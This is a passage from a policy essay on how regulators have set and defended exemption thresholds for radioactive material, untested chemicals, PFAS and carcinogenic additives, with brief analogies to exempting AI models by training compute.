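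Nobody noticed until January 1984, when a lorry carrying some of the bars happened to pass a radiation detector at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. By then builders had used the steel in new houses, and the Mexican authorities had to demolish hundreds of them.

This happened because the authorities had lost track of the machine, not because the law exempted it. The pellets together contained more than 10 trillion becquerels, over 100 million times the exemption limit for a small amount of cobalt-60. Even a single pellet was more than 10,000 times over the limit. To dilute the whole source to the bulk limit of 0.1 becquerels per gram, the foundries would have needed 100 million tonnes of steel, more than the entire American steel industry makes in a year.

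Taiwan had a similar accident at about the same time. Mills there melted cobalt-60 into reinforcing bars that went into apartment blocks, and the public learned of it only in 1992, after some residents had lived with the radiation for about a decade. Investigators have never established where the cobalt came from, but the usual explanation is again a lost radiation source.

These accidents still matter for exemptions, because ordinary scrap moves freely on the assumption that dangerous material is controlled elsewhere. A scrap dealer cannot see the difference between harmless steel and a lethal source, so the exemption for harmless steel depends on how well regulators control lethal sources. Many scrapyards and steel mills have since installed radiation detectors at their gates to check that assumption directly.

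They also show how long it can take for a route to be added to a list. The European experts worked out their limits for small amounts almost a decade after Juárez, yet none of the routes that Koželj and Slapar Borišek list involves a foundry. The omission probably did little harm, since a furnace would dilute a tonne of exempt metal with much more clean scrap. The 2005 bulk calculation does include foundries and contaminated houses, and for cobalt-60 the house was the route that mattered most.

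### What the method needs

The method depends on having a fairly complete list of routes to harm and knowing how much harm each unit of the measured quantity does through each route. The second requirement is easier to meet for radiation because dose is proportional to concentration and, under the linear no-threshold model, risk is proportional to dose. Regulators can therefore do the calculation once, at one becquerel per gram, and scale the result up or down.

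No such formula relates training compute to harm, so a legislator could not derive a compute limit in the same way. Even if somebody measured the expected harm from one model, they would have no reason to expect a tenth of that harm from a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

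## Exempting chemicals by dose and by tonnage

The IAEA could calculate a limit for cobalt-60 because physicists know how much radiation a becquerel of it gives off. Nobody has the equivalent information for most industrial chemicals. Companies sell tens of thousands of them, and most have never been through a cancer study in rats, which takes two years and is expensive. Toxicologists therefore estimate how toxic an untested chemical is likely to be from the chemicals they have tested, and set a dose limit based on that estimate. Governments have also exempted chemicals by weight, which is easier because every company knows how much it makes.

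### A safe dose for untested chemicals

The *threshold of toxicological concern* is a daily intake so low that a chemical is unlikely to harm anyone, even if nobody knows how toxic it is. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses it to decide which chemicals in food need further assessment. *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) explains that the assessor has to know the chemical's structure and estimate how much of it people swallow. The threshold does not replace tests that the law requires, and assessors should not use it if they already have enough data on the chemical itself.

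For cancer, the calculation starts from the TD50 of known carcinogens. This is the daily dose that causes cancer in half of the test animals, after correcting for tumours they would have had anyway, so a more potent carcinogen has a lower TD50. Toxicologists then draw a straight line from that dose down to zero, as in the linear no-threshold model:

lifetime risk = 0.5 × daily dose ÷ TD50

The dose that carries a one-in-a-million risk is therefore the TD50 divided by 500,000. For a carcinogen with a TD50 of 12.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that dose is 0.025 micrograms per kilogram, or 1.5 micrograms a day for someone who weighs 60 kilograms.

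The FDA applied this reasoning to 477 carcinogens, as it explained in *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1995). Their potencies formed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Most would pose a risk below one in a million if they made up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet for life. The FDA assumes that people eat and drink three kilograms a day, so 0.5 parts per billion comes to 1.5 micrograms a day.

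The FDA's threshold may not protect against unusually potent carcinogens, but the agency considered it very unlikely that an untested chemical would be both a carcinogen and far more potent than usual. That seems right for a chemical picked at random, but it is less convincing for one whose structure suggests that it can damage DNA, because such a chemical may well be a carcinogen. In 2004, Kroes and colleagues derived a threshold of 0.15 micrograms a day for these chemicals, a tenth of the FDA's, and EFSA adopted it.

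### The American rule for food packaging

American law treats a chemical that migrates from packaging into food as a food additive, which normally means a long FDA review. Under a 1995 rule, the FDA can exempt the chemical after a much shorter review if it makes up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of the diet.

According to Food Safety Magazine, the plastics industry petitioned in 1977 for a looser limit of 50 parts per billion, although that figure referred to the packaged food, not the whole diet. When the FDA proposed its own limit, eight commenters called it stricter than necessary, but none sent data to support a much higher one. One commenter wanted the agency to use the average TD50 of the 477 carcinogens. The FDA refused because weak carcinogens have very large TD50s and would dominate the average. For example, three carcinogens with TD50s of 1, 10 and 1,000 average 337, although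 two of them are far more potent than that.

The agency used the most common potency instead. This is better than the average, but it still describes a typical carcinogen, and the main concern is an unusually potent one. The 477 chemicals may also be unrepresentative. If researchers mostly test chemicals they already suspect, the set probably makes untested chemicals look more dangerous than they are, which errs on the side of caution. But the set gives little information about a new kind of chemical that nobody has thought to test.

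Some companies asked to decide for themselves whether a chemical qualified for exemption. The FDA kept that decision for itself, partly because experts often disagree about how to estimate exposure. It also wanted to know which chemicals were in use so that it could act if evidence of harm appeared later. Others asked the agency to exempt whole classes of chemicals after reviewing one or two members. It also refused this, citing a group of 75 dioxins whose toxicity varies widely with the number and position of their chlorine atoms.

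The FDA does not exempt known carcinogens under this rule, however weak they are, because a separate law bans carcinogenic additives.

### Effects other than cancer

For harms such as liver damage, toxicologists usually assume that a safe dose exists and look for the highest dose that has no effect on animals. In 1996 Munro and colleagues collected 2,941 of these no-effect doses for 613 chemicals. For each chemical they kept the lowest dose, from the most sensitive species, sex and type of harm. They divided results from shorter studies by three to allow for long-term exposure. *Developing an internal threshold of toxicological concern (iTTC)* reports that the lowest dose came from rats for 489 of the chemicals and from mice, hamsters or rabbits for the rest.

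Munro's group then sorted the chemicals by structure into three classes, using 33 questions that Cramer, Ford and Hall had published in 1978. Class I contains simple chemicals that the body breaks down efficiently. Class III contains those whose structure suggests toxicity or at least gives no reason to presume safety, and Class II contains those in between.

In each class, the researchers found the 5th percentile, the dose that is lower than 95 percent of the no-effect doses. They divided it by 100, the usual safety factor for applying animal results to people, and multiplied by a body weight of 60 kilograms. For Class III:

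0.15 milligrams per kg ÷ 100 × 60 kg = 0.09 milligrams, or 90 micrograms a day

EFSA uses the following thresholds. The animal doses in the last column follow from the thresholds by running the same calculation backwards.

| Type of chemical | Threshold (micrograms a day) | 5th percentile in animals (milligrams per kg a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Class I (137 chemicals tested) | 1,800 | 3 |
| Class II (28 tested) | 540 | 0.9 |
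| Class III (448 tested) | 90 | 0.15 |
| Organophosphates and carbamates | 18 | 0.03 |
| May damage DNA | 0.15 | (uses cancer risk instead) |

Organophosphates, which include many insecticides and nerve agents, have their own row because Kroes and colleagues found that their 5th percentile was about ten times lower than that of other nerve poisons.

The Class III figure is more reliable than the Class II figure. Only one or two chemicals determine the 5th percentile of Class II, and in 2012 EFSA recommended treating Class II chemicals as if they belonged to Class III. EFSA later kept Class II for the time being, on the advice of experts at a joint workshop with the World Health Organization. For Class III, *Threshold of Toxicological Concern*, an update limited to carcinogens that do not damage DNA directly, arrived at 2 micrograms per kilogram, slightly above Munro's 1.5. However, the update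 excluded chemicals that might build up in the body.

By definition, about 22 of the 448 chemicals in Class III have no-effect doses below the 5th percentile. The safety factor of 100 protects people from most of these, because a chemical's no-effect dose in animals would have to be 100 times lower than the 5th percentile to equal the threshold. A few kinds of chemical are that potent, and no reasonable safety factor covers them.

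### The cohort of concern

Toxicologists exclude the most potent carcinogens from the threshold and call them the *cohort of concern*. EFSA's list includes chemicals similar to aflatoxin (a poison from mould that grows on nuts and grain), azoxy compounds, N-nitroso compounds and benzidines. EFSA also excludes steroids and chemicals that may build up in the body, such as dioxins. If one of these chemicals turns up in food, an assessor has to evaluate it individually, however small the amount.

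EFSA excludes other substances because it has too little information about them. For example, it added organosilicon compounds to the list in 2019 because Munro's data set contains none, so the data set's 5th percentile may not apply to them. EFSA had not found them to be dangerous. Metals, proteins and nanomaterials are on the list for similar reasons. An unfamiliar kind of substance therefore does not qualify for the exemption by default.

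In 2019 EFSA took hydrazines, a family of nitrogen compounds, off the list because only two of the 57 in the cancer database exceeded a one-in-a-million risk at 0.15 micrograms a day. EFSA was evidently willing to let a class use the threshold even though about 4 percent of its members in the database exceeded that risk.

### Nitrosamines in valsartan

Many N-nitroso compounds would fail that test badly. One of them, the nitrosamine NDMA, has a TD50 in rats of about 0.096 milligrams per kilogram. By the formula above, the one-in-a-million dose for a 60-kilogram adult is about 0.012 micrograms a day. The lifetime risk would be 13 in a million at the 0.15-microgram threshold and about 130 in a million at 1.5 micrograms.

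Drug regulators set a general limit of 1.5 micrograms a day for impurities that may damage DNA. They accept a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000 because patients benefit from the drug. International guidelines from 2014 exclude nitrosamines from this limit. For NDMA, a nitrosamine, the same risk target gives a limit of 0.096 micrograms a day, about a sixteenth of the general limit.

In July 2018 regulators in Europe and the United States began recalling valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, after NDMA was found in the active ingredient from a Chinese manufacturer, Zhejiang Huahai. The company had changed its production process in 2012 to one in which a solvent could break down and react with sodium nitrite to form NDMA. Routine purity tests did not cover NDMA, so patients took contaminated tablets for years.

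The FDA tested valsartan tablets from several companies and found about 0.3 to 20 micrograms of NDMA in each contaminated tablet. It estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose every day for four years, one of them would develop cancer as a result. The linear formula gives a similar result. For a 60-kilogram adult, taking 20 micrograms a day for life would carry a risk of about one in 580, and taking it for only four years out of 70 reduces that to about one in 10,000.

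The worst tablets were far above even the general limit, so a regulator could have rejected them without an exclusion list. The list mattered for less contaminated tablets. A daily tablet with 0.3 micrograms of NDMA would easily pass the general limit, but it contains three times the limit for NDMA.

The list did not help anyone find the NDMA, though. It sets out what an assessor should do once somebody has found or predicted a nitrosamine. The manufacturer and the regulators had not realized that the new process could produce one, much as the experts who set radiation limits could overlook a route of exposure. After the recalls, regulators told companies to check their other medicines for nitrosamines, and they found more.

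### Why regulators used tonnage

Applying the threshold of toxicological concern requires an estimate of how much of a chemical people consume. This is possible for a chemical in a food wrapper, but much harder for a new industrial chemical that may end up in paint, electronics or a river. Production volume is available from the start. Training compute is attractive for the same reason, since a developer can count it before anyone has tested the model.

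In the United States, a company that wants to make a new chemical normally has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days in advance. The agency can exempt chemicals that "will not present an unreasonable risk". In 1981 chemical manufacturers petitioned the agency to exempt any chemical produced at up to 25,000 pounds (about 11,000 kilograms) a year. According to EPA's *Premanufacture Notification Exemption* (1993), the agency decided in 1985 that it could not set the limit as high as 10,000 kilograms without extra safeguards, such as having a qualified expert review each application first. Industry called the safeguards too burdensome, so the agency set the limit at 1,000 kilograms.

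Ten years later, the EPA raised the limit to 10,000 kilograms without requiring the expert review. By then, staff could quickly find toxicity data on chemicals with similar structures by computer, and they had reviewed thousands of new chemicals. EPA (1995) argued that smaller quantities generally mean less human exposure and less pollution, and that very few of the chemicals it had reviewed between 1,000 and 10,000 kilograms were much riskier than those below 1,000. It also conceded that volume was "only an indirect indicator" of exposure.

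The company has to apply for the exemption, and EPA then has 30 days to look for signs of serious harm, generally assuming that the company will make the full 10,000 kilograms. Until 2025, the company could start production if EPA had not made a decision by then. Once exempted, the company must keep to the uses and safety controls in its application. EPA cannot order tests under this procedure, though it can in a full review.

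EPA introduced another exemption in 1995, based on exposure instead of volume. A company can make any amount of a chemical if consumers will not come into contact with it, workers have adequate protection, and releases stay very low. For example, the concentration in rivers must normally be no more than one part per billion. Exposure is a better proxy for harm than volume, but the company has to know and control what happens to the chemical, whereas it can find the volume in its own accounts.

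The European Union's limit is lower, but its exemption is more automatic. Under REACH, its main chemicals law, a company must register any substance it makes or imports in quantities of one tonne or more a year, and must supply more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Below one tonne, it does not have to register, although bans on particular chemicals still apply. A company making 900 kilograms of a new chemical a year therefore gets a short government review in the United States and none in Europe. At 9,000 kilograms, it may qualify for the American exemption but must register in Europe.

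Both limits apply to a company's yearly production of one substance, regardless of how toxic it is or how long it lasts. The EU expects more data on larger quantities, which is sensible if most chemicals are roughly equally dangerous per kilogram. The NDMA case suggests that this assumption can be very wrong, since the one-in-a-million dose of NDMA differs by a factor of 130 from that of another carcinogen, whose TD50 is 12.5 milligrams.

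### How PFAS used the low-volume exemption

PFAS, or per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, are a large family of chemicals with strong bonds between carbon and fluorine. Manufacturers use them in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing, firefighting foam and computer chips. The bonds make them useful, but also make many of them extremely slow to break down. Researchers have linked some of the best-known ones to cancer, high cholesterol and weaker responses to vaccines.

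Chemicals that persist in the environment undermine the argument for a yearly weight limit. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 kilograms of a chemical each year and 1 percent of it escapes. If half of what remains in the environment breaks down each month, the amount there never exceeds about 12 kilograms. If none of it breaks down, the total reaches 3,000 kilograms after 30 years, even though the factory has stayed within its limit every year.

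Small weights can also matter. In 2024 EPA limited PFOA, one of the best-studied PFAS, to four parts per trillion in drinking water. One kilogram of PFOA is enough to bring 250 billion litres of water, or about 100,000 Olympic swimming pools, up to that limit. Other PFAS may be less toxic, but the toxicity of most of them is unknown.

By July 2021, companies held low-volume exemptions for more than 600 PFAS, according to a letter EPA sent them (EPA, 2021). The agency had received an application for each exemption and allowed it. After EPA began publishing applications in April 2020, the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, found that the agency was quickly approving most of those for PFAS (EDF, 2020).

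EPA became stricter in April 2021, when it announced that PFAS were unlikely to qualify. It then received eight more applications and refused them all, according to *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024). It classified all eight chemicals, or the substances they were likely to turn into, as persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic. It noted uncertainties in five cases, because its scoring method treats a chemical as a potential problem if its tendency to build up in the body is unknown. The eight refusals do not prove that the earlier 600 chemicals were dangerous. It seems more likely that EPA had changed how it treated missing data than that the earlier chemicals were so different.

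The December 2024 rule required EPA, from January 2025, to reject any low-volume application for a PFAS automatically, so the company would have to go through the full review. The rule defines PFAS by three chemical structures, so an official can tell from a diagram whether a substance is covered. The definition leaves out substances with only one fluorinated carbon, which are more likely to break down. The rule also requires companies to have EPA's approval before they start production under any low-volume exemption, even if the agency is late in deciding.

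Companies objected that PFAS differ too much to treat as one group and that EPA had no evidence that all of them were risky. The agency agreed that they differ and said it had made no finding about their risk. It excluded them from the exemption because it could rarely expect to show within 30 days that a PFAS was safe enough to exempt. This is a good answer, because the law requires EPA to find that an exempt chemical will not present an unreasonable risk, and being unable to make that finding is enough reason to refuse.

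However, refusing an exemption can delay a chemical for longer than the 90-day review deadline suggests. In *ACC statement on TSCA new chemicals review final procedural rule* (2024), published by Indian Chemical News, the American Chemistry Council complained that EPA was missing that deadline. EPA was still missing it in 2026, with 571 submissions waiting on 1 June, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026). It was also missing the 30-day deadline for low-volume exemptions, despite setting up a special team in 2025 to clear the backlog. EPA did offer to speed up reviews of PFAS that federal agencies or other critical users need, and it gives priority to chemicals for making semiconductors.

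### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Beveridge & Diamond still treated the December 2024 amendments as current in June 2026. The low-volume exemption currently exists only in EPA's regulations, so the agency can narrow it without Congress. Arnold & Porter (2026) reported that a draft Senate bill would write a modified version of the exemption into the statute.

In November 2025, EPA proposed an exemption from a different rule, which requires companies to report on PFAS they have made or imported. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*, companies would not have to report PFAS that make up 0.1 percent or less of a product. EPA also asked whether to add a threshold based on production volume. In April 2026, it postponed the start of reporting.

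The proposal would not reopen the low-volume exemption, but a limit on concentration does not cap the total amount. An importer of a million tonnes of goods could bring in 1,000 tonnes of PFAS without exceeding 0.1 percent, a hundred times what the low-volume exemption allows. The only consequence would be that EPA would know less about where PFAS are. But the FDA's reason for keeping control of packaging exemptions in 1995 applies here, since an agency without records will find it harder to act on later evidence of harm.

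### Excluding dangerous classes early or late

EFSA's Class III threshold for other toxic effects, 1.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day, would be far too high for some PFAS. In 2020 EFSA set a tolerable intake for four common PFAS combined, including PFOA, which works out at about 0.0006 micrograms per kilogram a day. The Class III threshold is roughly 2,400 times higher. EFSA doesn't allow the threshold to be used for chemicals that build up in the body, and an assessor can tell that this exclusion covers these PFAS without a specific study of them.

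Toxicologists excluded nitrosamines and dioxins because they already had data showing how potent these were. A list cannot include a danger that only the manufacturer knows about. EPA had much less data on PFAS in 1985, and companies were partly to blame. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a penalty of more than $10 million to settle EPA's allegations that the company had failed to report information about the risks of PFOA, some of it from 1981.

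Ignorance explains only part of the delay. In 1999 EPA adopted a policy on new chemicals that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, and its practice was to refuse low-volume exemptions for those likely to escape and expose people or wildlife. But its staff had to establish these properties for each chemical within 30 days, and they often had little data on PFAS. In 2010 the agency excluded many fluorinated polymers from a separate exemption because it could no longer conclude that they were safe enough, but it did not exclude PFAS as a class from the low-volume exemption for another 14 years.

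The difference lies mainly in what happens when information is missing. EFSA does not apply its threshold to types of chemical that are absent from its data. EPA's standard was supposed to work similarly, since the agency had to be satisfied that a chemical would not present an unreasonable risk, but hundreds of poorly understood PFAS passed. A list of excluded structures is cruder than case-by-case judgment and will catch some harmless chemicals, but it is much harder for a busy reviewer to get wrong.

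Variation among the members of a class supports both the FDA's refusal in 1995 to exempt whole classes and the decision to exclude a whole class from exemption. If some members are dangerous and nobody can quickly tell which, a regulator should not exempt them all, and it may reasonably require a full review of each. The effects of mistakenly exempting a persistent chemical may be impossible to undo, whereas a mistaken exclusion delays a company and costs it money.

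The late exclusion also left the old exemptions in place. In 2016 EPA had asked companies to give up exemptions for 82 long-chain PFAS, and they withdrew more than half. In 2021 it asked holders of all remaining PFAS exemptions to do the same, but offered little beyond public recognition. By April 2024 they had withdrawn 56. Earthjustice's *Petition to revoke low-volume and low-release & low-exposure exemptions* asked the agency to cancel approvals for about 600 PFAS. In the 2024 rule EPA chose to consider revocation case by case, partly because the semiconductor industry and the military might depend on some of the chemicals.

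Revoking an exemption had always been difficult. In 1993 EPA proposed a simpler procedure, but companies objected, fearing sudden interruptions to their business, and EPA kept the old one in its 1995 final rule. EPA said then that it had never revoked a low-volume exemption after the review period in the nine years since the scheme began. A company with an exemption from the 1990s can keep making its PFAS every year unless EPA revokes the exemption, even though EPA would reject the same application today without reviewing it.

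## Exemptions that legislators, courts and the public refused

The US EPA exempted hundreds of PFAS although it knew little about them. Other exemptions failed even though regulators had studied the risks and judged them small. Courts struck some down because the law did not allow them, and Congress cancelled one after a public outcry.

### The Delaney Clause

The Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) traces the best-known American ban on carcinogens to Aramite, a pesticide that the FDA had allowed in food in small amounts although it was known to cause cancer. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, said this had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked". In 1958 Congress adopted his wording, now called the Delaney Clause. It forbids regulators to treat a food additive as safe if it is found to "induce cancer" in people or animals, either when eaten or in another appropriate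 test.

Under the clause, scientists decide whether a test was sound and whether it shows that an additive causes cancer. If both are true, the clause bans the additive, however weak the carcinogen and however little of it people eat. When Congress extended the rule to dyes in 1960, the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, testified that nobody knew how to set a safe dose for a carcinogen. He promised to ask Congress for more discretion if that changed. The following year, Mantel and Bryan published their method for extrapolating to low doses.

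By the 1980s the FDA was using a one-in-a-million risk threshold for drug residues in meat, and it wanted similar freedom with additives. The Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* described how, in June 1985, the agency in effect replaced a rule against any risk with one that accepted minimal risk. Congress had not changed the law, so the FDA needed a legal argument for the change.

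### When an agency may ignore trifles

*Alabama Power v. Costle*, decided in 1979, concerned permits for new sources of air pollution. EPA had exempted some sources that emitted less than 50 tons a year. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to regulators, had to decide whether an agency could make exemptions that Congress had not written.

The court held that an agency may exempt cases in which regulation would achieve little or nothing, unless Congress "has been extraordinarily rigid". But the agency has to prove that a case is trivial, and it cannot exempt something merely because regulation would cost more than it was worth. The court told EPA to respect these limits if it tried again to justify the 50-ton exemption. Agencies also have some leeway when they lack the money, time or staff to carry out a law, but the court was especially sceptical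 of an agency that asked to be excused before it had tried.

An American agency therefore needs statutory authority to exempt something on the IAEA's second ground, that control would bring too little benefit. If Congress required every AI developer to test its models, for example, an agency could not use the *Alabama Power* doctrine to exempt small companies just because testing was expensive. It would have to show that testing their models would achieve almost nothing.

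The doctrine can still allow quite broad exemptions. In a later clean-air case, a court let EPA exempt small federal projects, even though the law covered "any activity", because such projects could not stop a state from meeting its air-quality goals.

### Two dyes for cosmetics

In August 1986 the FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics that people do not swallow, although it acknowledged that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red one. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and said it could generally exempt anything below one in a million.

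Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit judges assumed that the estimates were right and agreed that the risks were trivial. They noted that eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin every 250 days would carry a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, nine times the risk from the red dye. They thought the case would suit a *de minimis* exception if the statute allowed one, but they concluded that it did not and ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance".

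The wording of the law was the main obstacle. Congress had told the FDA to weigh exposure, cumulative effects and safety factors for other hazards, but had written that a dye "shall be deemed unsafe, and shall not be listed" once the agency found that it caused cancer. The legislative history also supported a strict reading. In 1960 some scientists had proposed letting officials permit a minute amount of a carcinogen if a group of experts thought it was probably harmless, which was close to what the FDA now wanted to do. A House committee had rejected the proposal because it would weaken the clause.

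The exemption also would not save the FDA any work, one of the usual reasons for ignoring trivial matters. The agency had to complete the animal tests and then a risk assessment before it could call the risk trivial.

The agency also argued, in a Justice Department brief, that a substance posing only a trivial risk does not "induce cancer" in the legal sense. The judges saw this as its first argument restated. The FDA's own scientists had already found that the dyes induced cancer in animals, and Congress had meant that finding to settle the matter.

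In the benzene decision, the Supreme Court had required OSHA to show that a risk was significant before regulating it, but the D.C. Circuit did not let the FDA consider whether a risk was significant. The rulings are compatible because the statutes differed, and neither ruling depended much on what level of risk was sensible.

The judges suggested that Congress might have wanted such a strict rule because cancer frightened people, dyes seemed to have little value beyond their looks, and Congress could always correct a mistake. This is a reasonable defence of a strict rule for lipstick, since society loses very little when it loses a shade of red. However, the judges also pointed out that the clause could make people less safe. A company barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million could switch to a dye that was toxic in some other way, with a risk of one in 10 million.

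Courts did allow some exemptions that fell outside the wording of the Delaney Clause. In *Scott v. Food and Drug Administration* (1984), the Sixth Circuit let the FDA approve Green No. 5, a dye that contained traces of a carcinogen. The approval did not contradict the clause because tests of the whole dye had not shown that it caused cancer. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit had also said that the FDA could ignore a negligible amount of a chemical migrating from packaging into food, although nobody in that case had suggested that the chemical caused cancer. An agency could therefore sometimes tolerate a trace of a carcinogen as an impurity when it would have to ban the same amount as an additive, even though the risk might be identical.

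### Pesticides and the 1996 reform

The Delaney Clause applied unevenly to pesticide residues. EPA could set a limit for a carcinogenic pesticide on raw crops, and the same limit usually covered food made from them. But if processing raised the concentration above that limit, the residue counted as a food additive and fell under the clause.

Suppose the limit for a pesticide on grapes is 10 parts per million, and it takes four kilograms of grapes to make one kilogram of raisins. If all the residue stays on the fruit, grapes at the limit become raisins with 40 parts per million, which the Delaney clause forbids. But a more dangerous pesticide could remain legal on a crop that people eat fresh. A 1987 National Academies study called this the "Delaney paradox" and suggested that whether a residue became more concentrated might have little to do with how much cancer it caused.

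In 1988 EPA announced that it would allow such residues if the cancer risk was negligible. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, this generally meant a lifetime risk of at most one in a million. EPA kept its approvals for four carcinogenic pesticides found in foods such as raisins, flour and cottonseed oil. Opponents challenged the approvals, and in 1992 the Ninth Circuit, an appeals court in California, ruled against EPA for much the same reasons as the D.C. Circuit. It rejected EPA's argument that Congress had not been thinking of pesticides when it passed the clause, pointing out that Aramite was a pesticide.

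The ruling's immediate effect on growers is hard to judge. A state official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that growers used one of the pesticides, benomyl, on about 40 California crops that went into processed food. But a spokesman for the California Farm Bureau said that the four chemicals were not widely used on such crops and that farmers could probably find alternatives. He was more worried about which pesticides would be next. EPA's policy was also to cancel a pesticide's approval for a raw crop if it could not approve the residue in processed food, so banning a pesticide in raisins could have led to a ban on its use on grapes.

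Osteen argued more broadly in *Pesticide Regulation Issues* that the clause can raise farmers' costs and increase the risk to health or the environment, because it does not let regulators compare a pesticide with its alternatives.

Congress changed the law in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, largely to solve the problems the clause had caused for pesticides, according to *The Consequences of Consensus* (Cross, 1997). The act put raw and processed food under one standard, "reasonable certainty" of no harm. That standard let EPA accept a negligible cancer risk, and so gave a legal basis to the exemption that the court had refused. In return, EPA had to add up a person's exposure to a pesticide from food, water and the home, and give extra protection to children.

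Several newspapers reported that Congress had repealed the Delaney Clause, which Turner (1998) disputed. The clause still applied to dyes and other food additives.

### Red No. 3

In January 2025, the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines. The FDA's *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025) explains that the dye can cause thyroid tumours in male rats by raising the level of a hormone to which rats are much more sensitive than people. Studies in people had found no convincing evidence that the dye consistently changed thyroid hormones.

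The FDA estimated that people consume at most 0.25 milligrams of the dye per kilogram of body weight a day. The highest dose without thyroid effects in male rats was 35.8 milligrams per kilogram a day. The order gives the margin as 210-fold, but these figures work out to 143-fold. Both exceed the usual safety factor of 100. The FDA (2025) told the public that the evidence did not support claims that the dye put people at risk, but that the law required it to act.

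The FDA had known about the rat tumours for decades. In 1990 it cited them when it stopped allowing the dye in cosmetics and skin treatments, but it left the older approval for food and swallowed medicines in place for more than 30 years. It revoked that approval only after the Center for Science in the Public Interest and others petitioned it in 2022, and it gave food companies until January 2027 to change their recipes and drug companies until January 2028.

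So the clause was both too strict and poorly enforced. The ban prevents no cancers if the FDA is right about the mechanism. Although the ban was supposed to be automatic, it would have left people exposed for a generation if the dye had been dangerous to them.

### Below Regulatory Concern

The NRC had a much better legal case for its exemptions. The Atomic Energy Act lets it exempt radioactive material that poses no unreasonable risk. In 1985 Congress told it to develop a way to exempt waste with so little radioactivity that it was "below regulatory concern". The commission issued a policy on waste in 1986 and a much broader one on 3 July 1990.

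The policy, published in the Federal Register (1990), covered four kinds of release. Owners of old nuclear sites could open slightly contaminated land and buildings to any use. Companies could sell products containing small amounts of radioactive material, send very low-level waste to ordinary landfills, and recycle slightly contaminated metal and equipment. By one estimate, up to 30 percent of the radioactive waste from commercial nuclear plants could have gone to landfills.

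The criteria used the rem, an older unit equal to a hundredth of a sievert. One millirem is therefore 10 microsieverts, the dose the IAEA considers trivial.

| What the policy limited | Limit per year | In sieverts | Estimated risk at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose to the most exposed group, for most practices | 10 millirem | 100 microsieverts | 1 fatal cancer per 2,900 people over a lifetime |
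| The same, for consumer products and recycled material | 1 millirem | 10 microsieverts | 1 fatal cancer per 29,000 people over a lifetime |
| Total dose from one practice | 1,000 person-rem | 10 person-sieverts | 1 fatal cancer every two years |

A "practice" was a whole kind of activity, such as selling smoke detectors, and the NRC promised to define practices broadly so that nobody could split one up to escape control. Below these limits, applicants would not have to analyse whether they could reduce doses further. The commission could also exempt a practice with doses above the limits if it decided that reducing them was not worthwhile.

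It defended the individual limits by comparing them with risks that people ignore. Someone who moved from Washington to Denver would receive an extra 60 to 70 millirem a year from natural background radiation, and a return flight across the country would add about 5 millirem. It was choosing a level of risk below which it thought further regulation was unwarranted, and it said that it was not claiming low doses were harmless.

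Commissioner James Curtiss supported the policy but thought the collective limit was ten times too high. If the NRC exempted 15 practices near the limit, he wrote, it should expect five to ten cancers or other health effects a year. A single practice could also produce about nine times the collective dose that the public received from routine releases by all American reactors combined in 1986. Chairman Kenneth Carr replied that products already on the market produced similar collective doses. Smoke detectors accounted for about 800 person-rem a year and watches with tritium paint for 1,200.

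Cochran, a physicist at the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, called the policy "tantamount to a license to kill" in *Definitely Not Below Regulatory Concern*. He calculated that the individual limits were 50 and 500 times looser than the one-in-a-million guideline for pesticides in food. Maine, Minnesota, Vermont, Iowa and Pennsylvania passed laws against putting the exempted waste in landfills. Maine also joined Public Citizen and 28 other groups in suing the NRC.

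In February 1991 the NRC stopped acting on requests to exempt waste and tried to negotiate with its critics. It extended the pause to the whole policy in July. The talks ended in December because the NRC could not get all the affected groups to take part. Congress revoked both policies in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, and the NRC formally withdrew them in August 1993 (NRC, 1993).

### Why the policy failed

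The FDA's exemptions for dyes and the EPA's for pesticides had failed because the agencies lacked legal authority, but the NRC clearly had the power to exempt material. Even after Congress revoked its policy, the commission could grant exemptions one at a time. The NRC's problems were mostly political, though some of the objections were good.

The people who would receive the doses had no practical way to refuse them. Cochran argued that comparing total costs with total benefits would be unfair because the nuclear industry would get most of the benefit while future generations bore most of the cost. The NRC also declined to consider whether a practice was useful enough to justify any dose. Carr said that the people affected, such as customers and residents near contaminated sites, should make that choice. But he weakened this answer by also opposing letting states keep exempted waste out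 of their landfills.

Carr feared that a patchwork of state rules would make it impossible to plan and pay for cleaning up old sites. The difficulty was real, but Curtiss thought it "incongruous" to call waste too harmless for federal concern and then dictate how states handled it. By September 1990, Congress had before it bills that would let states regulate the exempted waste themselves, and the NRC (1990) was writing to the committee chairman about them.

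Another problem was that nobody could check the doses after the material was released. The policy's appendix explained that officials could usually measure radioactivity only while the material was still under control, and would then rely on models of how people might encounter it. The NRC promised cautious assumptions and periodic reviews, and Carr said it would "closely monitor" whether the same people were exposed to several exempt practices. It is hard to see how it could have done this, because if contaminated steel went into a frying pan and contaminated rubble went under a playground, no record would show that one family used both.

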